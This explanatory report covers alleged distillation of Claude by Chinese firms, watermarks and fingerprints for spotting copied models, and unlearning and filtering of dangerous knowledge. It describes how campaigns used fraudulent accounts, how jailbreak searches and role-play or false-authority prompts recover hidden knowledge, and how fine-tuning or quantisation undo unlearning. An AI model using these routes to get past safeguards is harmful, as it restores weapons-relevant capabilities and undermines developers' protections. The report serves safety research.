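The number of exchanges a company had with Claude is not the number of training examples it obtained. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

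Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at accounts and traffic. Alibaba, for instance, added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and at the campaign's peak sent requests from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Such evidence can be strong, but outsiders cannot check most of it because Anthropic holds the records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation. It can learn less from its logs when a company buys its data from others. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had collected them from other people's use of Claude.

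Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US officials raised it in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, AsiaOne reports. The US agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

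China's Ministry of Commerce also accuses the United States of a double standard, saying that American companies distil Chinese models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers build products on Chinese open models. The parallel is weaker than it seems, because developers of open-weight models invite others to build on them, whereas the campaigns Anthropic describes relied on false identities and stolen payment cards.

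It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

### Secret triggers

An owner who plans ahead can put a model watermark into the weights:

1. The owner chooses some secret inputs and an unusual response to each.
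2. The owner fine-tunes the model to give those responses, ideally without changing its other behaviour.
3. If a suspicious service appears, the owner sends it the secret inputs and counts how many of the responses match.

The owner needs only ordinary access to the service. If an unrelated model would give any one of the expected responses with probability q, and the responses are independent, it matches all n of them with probability

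qⁿ.

When q is 1%, a watermark is convincing even after fine-tuning has erased four of its ten triggers, because an unrelated model would match six or more of the ten only about once in five billion tries.

Fine-tuning, merging or pruning (deleting some of the weights) may erase a model's fingerprint. *CTCC* (2025), which spreads its secret trigger over several turns of a conversation, tested fingerprints after all three kinds of change, with up to 52,000 fine-tuning examples. ProFlingo, an older method, held up better under merging and fine-tuning than under pruning. A thief who controls the service can also hide a fingerprint by blocking unusual inputs or rewriting the model's answers. Triggers are of little use for detecting distillation, because the student model learns from ordinary questions that almost never contain the secret input.

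A dishonest accuser could search a rival's model for odd responses and then claim to have planted them. *iSeal* (2025) tries to prevent this by tying its fingerprint to a secret key, and tests whether someone with a guessed key can make a false claim. An owner could also prove that they chose the triggers in advance by depositing a hash of them with a third party before releasing the model.

### Fingerprints that need no preparation

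If both weight files are available, an investigator can compare them directly. One measure is the cosine similarity between two lists of weights,

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (|w| |v|),

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. For a million random weights with an average of zero, chance produces values of around 0.001. If fine-tuning moves the weights by 5% of their overall length in an unrelated direction, the similarity to the original is still above 0.998.

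Merging usually combines models fine-tuned from the same original, so the merged model stays close to that original, but it is harder to tell which fine-tuned models went into it. A thief can also reorder the units in a layer and adjust the next layer to match. The model then gives the same answers, but comparing its weights with the original's position by position fails to reveal the copy.

Investigators can look for signs that one model was copied from another by comparing the two models' internal activity on the same inputs. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, warn that such comparisons may find high similarity between unrelated models, and that fingerprints taken from the weights can be sensitive to changes in the file. Their method follows how a model's computation develops. They report that it reliably separated related from unrelated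 models, including after fine-tuning, merging and reordering.

Methods that read a model's weights or internal activity are easy to use if the suspected copy has been published. If it is offered only as a closed service, the original model's owner would need cooperation from the company running it, or an order from a court or regulator.

Behaviour can also help to identify a distilled model. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) trained some student models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then compared how well a suspect model and each group predicted the teacher's reasoning. The test identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. At that level, it would wrongly flag about one innocent model in fifty, which is too many for a public accusation. The study was also small, with one teacher and one type of student.

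### Traces of watermarked text

A student model trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark's word preferences. Researchers call such text "radioactive". In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small model on about 14 million tokens, some of them from a watermarked teacher model.

If the owner has the student's weights, they can feed it watermarked text and check whether its predictions favour the green tokens. Even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, the chance of a model not trained on watermarked text producing such a strong result was below 1 in 100,000. The signal is weaker if the owner can see only the student's answers. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that detection then works if at least 10% of the training data is watermarked.

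Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive test that also needs only the student's answers:

1. The owner collects about a million tokens of answers from the suspect.
2. For these answers, the software calculates how the weights of a small reference model would have to change to make it more likely to write them.
3. It does the same for text that the teacher wrote with its real watermark key and with 999 decoy keys.
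4. It removes the changes that ordinary models have in common, then ranks the keys by how closely the remaining changes match the suspect's.

If b of the M decoy keys match at least as well as the real key, the probability that an innocent model would do this well is

p = (1 + b) / (M + 1).

With 999 decoys, the lowest possible false positive rate is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the test detected 79% of 1,200 distilled models when the watermark depended on the shortest stretch of preceding text tested, and 45% when it depended on the longest. The previous method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

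The results depend heavily on what happened to the student and what the owner asks it. The table shows detection rates for students that learned mathematics, with the easiest watermark setting and a 1% false positive rate.

| Situation | Distilled models caught |
|---|---|
| Tested on the same kind of mathematics | 100% |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits, or 10% of them pruned | 100% |
| Further training on unmarked multilingual mathematics | 16% |
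| Further training on unmarked general reasoning | 1% |
| Tested on computer code | 5% |
| Tested on ordinary chat | 1% |

Further training on general reasoning reduced detection to the level of chance. A test that used the student model's weights still caught 82% of those models, but it also used the exact text the student had learned from, which an owner may not be able to identify. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that deliberate removal methods, including targeted paraphrasing of the training text, can eliminate the inherited watermark.

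Detection also depends on the share of training data that is watermarked. In the hardest setting, Chang and colleagues' test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples were watermarked, and needed 75% to detect more than nine in ten student models. A company that trains a model on the outputs of many teacher models may stay below 10% for each of them without trying to hide anything.

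Claude's watermark may also be hard to find in real student models because the 2026 campaigns often targeted coding, where text watermarks are weak. Researchers are looking for stronger marks. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) rewrite the teacher's reasoning so that it carries a signature and is less useful for training, and they report essentially no false alarms. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a teacher can leave a mark even if it only scores the student's answers. That would be relevant to Zhipu and Xiaomi, which Anthropic says also used Claude as a judge.

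A positive test shows that a model learned from the teacher's text, but not how the developer got that text. People post AI-written material all over the web, so a developer may collect it by accident. The less sensitive tests have an advantage here because they usually miss small amounts of accidental contamination.

### Three disputed copies

In May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama 3-V, a model that could interpret images, and said it had cost under $500 to train. Users soon noticed that its code and structure closely matched MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The MiniCPM developers had trained their model to read ancient characters on bamboo strips, using images they had labelled themselves and never published. When they tested Llama 3-V, it could read the characters too, and made many of the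 same mistakes.

This was strong evidence of copied weights, because a team without the images could not plausibly have learned the same errors. The unpublished skill worked much like a secret trigger, though nobody had designed it as one. The two students apologised and withdrew the model.

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group measured how widely the weights varied in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns. Huawei denied that it had continued training another company's model. A high correlation is suspicious, but it did not settle the dispute alone, because models with similar designs may show similar patterns. Its value as evidence depends on how often unrelated models score as high.

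According to TechRadar, the Trump administration has claimed that Moonshot made Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied that such accusations "lack any actual evidence" and fail to account for how soon Chinese models appear after American ones. The timing is a weak defence because a developer can add another model's answers late in training.

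But Anthropic's report better supports an accusation about Claude's Opus models than the one about Fable. It attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and in the ten-day sample it describes, the vast majority of the relayed requests went to Opus. The only attempt to copy Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards and turned to models it considered less protected. A watermark test could not have settled the matter either, because Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August, after Kimi K3 came out.

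### What is recognition worth?

Recognising a stolen or copied model is most useful against someone a court or regulator can reach, for example in a trade-secret lawsuit or a dispute over an open-weight model's licence.

Distillation is harder to punish because it is not in itself illegal. A developer can sue a customer for breaking its terms, but a company that bought transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to those terms. In such a case, account logs that show who collected the transcripts and tests that find traces of them in the student model can support each other as evidence.

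Governments can also use this evidence to justify sanctions, which US officials threatened in July. A government would need a strict threshold for a positive result, especially if it tested many models. An independent laboratory could hold the watermark key and run the test, so that neither the accuser nor the accused controlled the result.

According to The Next Web, the US agencies also advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. Companies can do this without proof of distillation. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing, so this response needs more safeguards than closing an account, which the customer can notice and contest.

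None of these remedies removes the copied abilities. A court can order a company to shut down a service, but it cannot recall a distilled model whose weights are already public. The distilled model may also be more dangerous than the original. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model, and that its research found such a model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested exchanges contained little about them. A stolen model cannot be recognised at all if the thief runs it only in private.

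## How is dangerous knowledge removed from a model?

Unlearning was originally meant for deleting one person's data, and researchers have an exact definition of success for that task. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a model that behaves like one trained on everything except the forget set, the data to be deleted. Retraining from scratch without the forget set meets this definition perfectly, but training a leading model costs far too much to repeat for every deletion request. Most methods instead try to approximate this result by briefly fine-tuning the finished model.

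This definition does not suit dangerous knowledge, because nobody can list every document that helps a model learn how to make a weapon. A model retrained without a particular set of virology papers would meet the definition, but it might still be dangerous because it could learn the same facts from textbooks.

Barez and colleagues also distinguish knowledge, such as a single fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many facts and skills. The forget set can only be a sample of what the developer wants to remove, so the method has to generalise from it. The developer has to judge the method by what the model can still do.

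### Refusing and not knowing

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in its weights. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the refusal, can still extract that knowledge. Unlearning is supposed to remove the knowledge from the weights so that a jailbreak cannot extract it.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested whether unlearning withstands attack on Yi-34B, an open-weight model. They used a program that searches for a string of characters that will make the model answer, and it overcame the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computation. The test was small, with one question on biology and one on cybersecurity.

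The gibberish is also a reason to doubt that the knowledge is gone, because a model that lacked a fact would more likely give a fluent wrong answer. *ConceptGuard* (2026) notes evidence that current methods may only obscure knowledge, and treats unlearning as only a candidate solution.

### Training in reverse

Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training step, so that each weight moves in the direction that increases the error L on the forget set:

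w → w + η · ∂L/∂w.

This makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, but it soon destroys the model's other abilities too. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. In their tests, performance on other tasks quickly fell to zero.

The model collapses because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Let p be the probability the model gives to a token it should forget, and l the score behind that probability. The rate at which ln p changes with l is

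1 − p.

In ordinary training, the push on a token's score fades as the model learns, because p, the probability the model gives that token, rises towards 1. Gradient ascent lowers p towards 0, so the push is strongest once the model has already forgotten the token.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It adapts a training method that shows a model pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse ones, which here are the forget set. If the original model gave an answer probability p₀ and the current model gives it p, NPO minimises the average of

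(2/β) · ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β is a positive number the developer chooses. Writing r for p/p₀, each NPO step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. If β is 1, the multiplier drops to about 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, so the model mostly stops changing in response to text it has already forgotten. As β approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent again.

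Developers usually add a term that rewards good predictions on the retain set. Without one, a model could score well on forgetting by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark that uses biographies of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the biographies and then try to make it forget some of them. Earlier methods worked poorly when the model had to forget even 10% of the data, while versions of NPO gave reasonable results at 50%. But the model had learned these facts from a small, known set of documents at the end of its training. Knowledge of virology comes from documents spread throughout pre-training, so success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove it.

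Another method uses task vectors. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, records how much each weight changed, and subtracts those changes from the original weights. Barez and colleagues describe this as easy to do but sensitive to its settings.

### Scrambling the model's internal signals

As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Li and colleagues designed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) to change these activations instead of working on the model's answers directly. RMU fine-tunes the model to minimise

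L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

where

L_forget = the average over forget-set tokens t of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²,

L_retain = the average over retain-set tokens t of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖².

The terms have the following meanings:

- M_old(t) is the original model's list of activations for token t at one chosen layer. M_new(t) is the same list in the model that RMU is changing.
- u is a list of random numbers, scaled to have length 1. It gives a direction, which stays fixed throughout the process.
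- c sets how large the new activations should be. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for one model and 300 for two others.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists.
- α sets how much the retain set matters. Li and colleagues used values from 350 to 1,600.

The forget term is lowest when every token of dangerous text produces the same meaningless activations, c·u, so later layers receive no useful information. The retain term penalises any change in how the model processes harmless text.

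RMU changes only three layers and takes at most a few hundred training steps. Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages about hacking from GitHub as the forget set, and general text from Wikipedia as the retain set. They also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better without them, since training on closely related text could restore some of the knowledge being removed.

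It is unclear how much knowledge RMU removes. Li and colleagues concede that it may obscure knowledge more than erase it, because it changes so few layers. An earlier version pushed the activations towards those of a novice, but the researchers found that the benefit came from making the activations larger, not from pushing them in that direction. Barez and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributes much of the effect to noise that the altered model adds when it detects a dangerous topic. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods of this kind for disturbing activations without regard to which features carry the dangerous knowledge.

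### What RMU scored

Li and colleagues also created the test that most researchers in this area use, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

The questions are a proxy because publishing dangerous ones would help attackers. Experts wrote questions on topics that lead up to dangerous knowledge, lie close to it or form part of it, then removed anything sensitive. They kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions as a private test. One model scored similarly on the private and public questions before and after unlearning, which suggests the public biology questions are a reasonable proxy.

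The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU, with MMLU as the test of general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B removed less of the dangerous knowledge and did more damage to the model's general abilities. The one that worked best on biology lowered the biology score only to 43.8%, and it lowered the MMLU score by seven points.

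If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy A is k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

k = (A − 0.25) / 0.75.

By this measure, RMU cut the share of biology questions that Yi-34B could answer correctly without guessing from about 67% to 8%. The remaining 8% is probably not luck, because Yi-34B scored 5.7 percentage points above chance on 1,273 questions, where pure guessing gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

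However, a model can score well above 25% without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore made a harder version of the biology test by removing every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868 questions.

The three RMU models scored well below 46%. A score near 25% may therefore mean that a model can no longer process the question properly, rather than that it lacks the knowledge.

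Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is less informative, because a model may know many facts without being able to combine them into a workable plan. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model can use software tools or interpret a photograph of an experiment.

A model's low score on a test of dangerous knowledge can depend on how the questions are worded. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that a model may fail a question but answer it when it is reworded. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training a simple program to read the answers from the model's activations, and the program did only slightly better than chance. But further fine-tuning restored the model's cybersecurity knowledge. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which proposes a newer method,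 warns that passing current benchmarks does not prove the information is impossible to recover.

### Keeping it out of the training data

A developer can avoid having to remove dangerous knowledge by keeping it out of the training data. This requires a filter that can sort hundreds of millions of documents with little compute.

O'Brien and colleagues built one with two stages:

1. A program looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. About 92% of documents pass at this stage.
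2. A small AI classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it considers dangerous.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models. The strictest filter did not use the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8% of the pre-training data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

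Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on the dangerous questions. A chatbot that can search the web may therefore find what its developer filtered out. Circuit breaking, a relative of RMU, helped in this test because it impairs how the model processes dangerous text, whatever the source.

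The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping the model could not tell which facts were true. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### When the filter makes mistakes

A filter's recall is the share of dangerous documents it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it removes that are dangerous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier had 98% recall but only 44% precision. If a collection contained a million dangerous documents, a filter with those figures would miss 20,000 of them and remove about 1.2 million harmless ones. The missed documents matter because larger models can learn more from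 a few examples, and the harmless documents removed may include useful science.

In August 2025 Anthropic published a trial of filtering for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six classifiers using the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

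The best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, scored 0.96. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the researchers used a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, that scored 0.94.

Anthropic then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it measures accuracy above chance, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model scored so little above chance that the trial provides limited evidence about how well filtering would work on a highly capable model.

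The trial also showed that a classifier's test score can be misleading. Adding the top-scoring classifier as a second step made the filter worse, and the resulting model contained slightly more knowledge about weapons than one trained without any filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because they had tested the classifiers on documents written by AI, which differ from real training data.

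Filters can target individual tokens in the training data instead of whole documents, which keeps the rest of a mostly harmless page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They either left the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank.

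Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering while doing less damage to ability in biology. It also worked better as models grew. Blanking out the tokens left the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent was only about 1/30. The trend is encouraging, but leading models are hundreds of times larger than the largest one tested.

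Filtering is common, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers that mentioned filtering for harmful content gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result. Some current filters are fairly general. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing explicit content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

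A developer also has to choose what to filter before training begins. If testers later find a dangerous ability that the filter missed, the developer must train the model again or fall back on unlearning.

### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

Shilov and colleagues let the model learn the dangerous material, but only in a part they can delete. Their method, selective gradient masking, works as follows:

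1. The developer reserves a small part of every layer. In one experiment, this was 1 of 32 attention heads, which relate tokens to one another, and 64 of 2,048 other units.
2. When the model trains on a document labelled dangerous, the software updates only the reserved part.
3. When it trains on a document labelled harmless, the software switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
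4. When the label is uncertain, the software trains the whole model as usual.
5. After training, the developer sets all the weights in the reserved part to zero.

The method can tolerate some labelling errors because, once the reserved part has begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled documents on that subject also mostly change that part. With a data filter, the model learns from every dangerous document the filter misses, and nobody can delete that knowledge afterwards.

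Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, their model retained less biology than models trained on filtered data. The method needed about 6% more computing power to reach a given level of general knowledge. The model had only 254 million parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a leading model.

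A developer could also get two models from a single training run by keeping a private copy from before the deletion. With data filtering, it would have to train each model separately.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to finished models that contain separate "experts". The method trains certain experts on dangerous text and the original experts on general text, while most of the rest of the model stays frozen. The dangerous knowledge in the original experts should then fade, and the developer can remove the experts that now hold it.

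### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer can also distil an unlearned model into a new one that starts from random weights. If unlearning has only hidden some knowledge, the new model is still unlikely to learn it, because that knowledge no longer appears in the outputs it is trained on.

Lee and colleagues tested this method in 2025. According to Rathi and Radford, the new model could match one trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters. The method also requires training a second model from scratch, which gives up much of the saving that makes unlearning attractive.

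### What harmless users lose

RMU reduces overall MMLU accuracy only slightly, but it causes much larger losses in the subjects closest to the forget set. The table shows Li and colleagues' results for four of MMLU's 57 subjects, as percentages of correct answers before and after RMU.

| Model | Virology | Computer security | College biology | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52 → 26 | 65 → 45 | 68 → 63 | 50 → 49 |
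| Yi-34B | 57 → 22 | 84 → 46 | 89 → 84 | 63 → 57 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50 → 34 | 80 → 58 | 83 → 81 | 64 → 67 |

Two of the models fell to about chance on the virology section of MMLU, although it consists of ordinary exam questions that a medical student might need help with. If every subject counts equally, a 35-point drop in one subject lowers the MMLU average by only 0.6 points. A developer that reports only the average could therefore make unlearning seem to do almost no damage to a model's useful knowledge.

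Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. Data filters can cause similar damage. In Anthropic's trial, overly strict filtering mainly harmed the model's abilities in ordinary chemistry and biology.

In cybersecurity, defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid them. A programmer who used such a model could end up with less secure software.

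A model might also need to know something about a danger to properly refuse requests about it. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were harder to teach how to respond to toxic requests. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Not knowing a technical subject may therefore hinder refusal less than not knowing abusive language does.

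Side effects can also build up. A company may have to repeat unlearning each time testers find another dangerous ability, and Barez and colleagues warn that each round starts from a model that previous rounds have damaged.

The developer of a closed model can spare some users these losses. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and letting virologists and security professionals use the original if they pass a check of their identity and intended use. The developer of an open-weight model has no such option, because it cannot choose who downloads the original.

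## Does the removed knowledge come back?

In most experiments, a little further training brings back much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove, so unlearning may have hidden the knowledge instead of erasing it. A model that has lost a fact can relearn it only from text that states or implies it, but much less may be enough to uncover a fact that is still in the weights.

Researchers call this return of knowledge relearning. One way to measure it is the recovery rate,

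R = (A_relearned − A_unlearned) / (A_original − A_unlearned),

where each A is the model's accuracy on questions about the removed subject. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 64% of the questions correctly at first, 31% after unlearning and 60% after some further training. The recovery rate is (60 − 31) / (64 − 31), or 88%.

A model may have learned the knowledge again from the new training text, so a high recovery rate does not prove that the knowledge had only been hidden. The most informative experiments therefore keep the answers out of that text.

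### Training on harmless text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on general paragraphs based on public articles, and checked that the paragraphs did not answer the test questions. They tested the models on WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge described earlier, but removed the answer choices so that the models had to write their own answers. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent, and rose to 6.2 after training on the harmless paragraphs.

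They found the same effect with fiction. After they made a model forget text from the Harry Potter books, it could no longer name Hermione Granger. They then trained it on passages from the forgotten text that never mentioned her, and it could name her again.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, needed only ten examples from the retain set, which does not contain the knowledge being tested. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% before any protection.

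| Protection | Accuracy with protection | After training on ten examples | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

RMU, which scrambles a model's internal signals, was easier to undo than ordinary refusal training. NPO was harder to undo but damaged general knowledge more, lowering the MMLU score by six points, compared with one for RMU. After training on 1,000 harmless examples, all three models fully recovered the knowledge.

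Łucki and colleagues also restored the knowledge without any training. They cancelled a pattern in the RMU model's activations while it was running, and its accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. This is the clearest evidence that RMU hides knowledge, because the weights stayed the same and so the model could not have learned anything new.

### Facts the attacker never supplied

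Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, someone who examined the unlearned weights would have no better chance of giving the right year than someone who had never seen them.

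Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested it with independent facts:

1. They made Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, forget a collection of facts, such as the years of historical events.
2. They retrained it on 628 of those facts.
3. They tested it on 157 others, which nobody could work out from the first group.

For knowledge from pre-training, retraining on the first group also improved accuracy on the second, which would not have happened if unlearning had erased everything. The unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU.

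That 88% is the ratio of two accuracies, not the recovery rate defined above, although the invented example also gives 88%. The ratio makes recovery look larger because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 64%, a model that guessed at random among four answers would score about 25%, which is 39% of the original's accuracy.

The results were different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger invented people and birthdays, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then used unlearning to remove them. The ratio after retraining was below 35% for two of the three methods, but still high for the third, RMU. This is further reason to distrust good results on TOFU, where models also learn the facts through fine-tuning.

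The test can show that a method has hidden knowledge, but it cannot prove that the knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also covers only separate facts, not skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent pieces.

### Recovery by rounding

Knowledge can also return when someone compresses a model to run on a cheaper computer. This usually involves quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities. On average, the unlearned models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but this rose to 83% after compression to four bits per weight.

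Simple quantisation rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8. At four bits, the step is 0.1. If unlearning moves another weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. At eight bits, the step is about 0.006, so the two values stay distinct.

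If weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, a change of size δ, smaller than Δ, survives rounding with probability

δ/Δ.

In the example, a change of 0.02 survives 20% of the time, and a change of 0.001 survives only 1% of the time. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same basic explanation, that the compressed unlearned model can become almost identical to the compressed original.

Developers keep the changes small during unlearning because large ones damage the rest of the model. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Zhang and colleagues note that unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less. By comparison, Meta used 0.0003 to train Llama 3 8B. When Zhang and colleagues tried larger steps in selected parts of the model, less of the removed knowledge came back, but the results became very sensitive to the settings.

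People can compress a model without training data or any skill as attackers, and they may have no interest in the removed knowledge. Developers should therefore test the compressed versions people will use as well as the original file.

### Asking in a different way

Users who cannot change a model can still try to recover removed knowledge with different prompts. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested this on a three-billion-parameter version of Llama in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a preprint from August. They taught the model about TOFU's invented authors, used each of four methods to make it forget two of them, and had another AI model write prompts to get the information back. The prompts used tricks such as role-play and false claims of authority.

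The prompts succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO and 84.3% against RMU, with the other two methods in between. They succeeded 87.5% of the time against the model before unlearning, so unlearning made little difference. Yet three of the four methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of forgetting.

These success rates may be too high. An AI judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a success. A person who checked ten responses agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. Some answers are also easy to guess. One example of supposedly recovered knowledge is that an author named Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City.

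The attack also relied on a judge that had the correct answers, which a real attacker would lack. The attacking model rewrote its prompts until the judge flagged a leak. Someone trying to extract unknown information would not know which of several fluent answers was right. The study is good evidence that a high forgetting score does not guarantee resistance to clever prompts, but weaker evidence of how much an attacker without the answers could learn.

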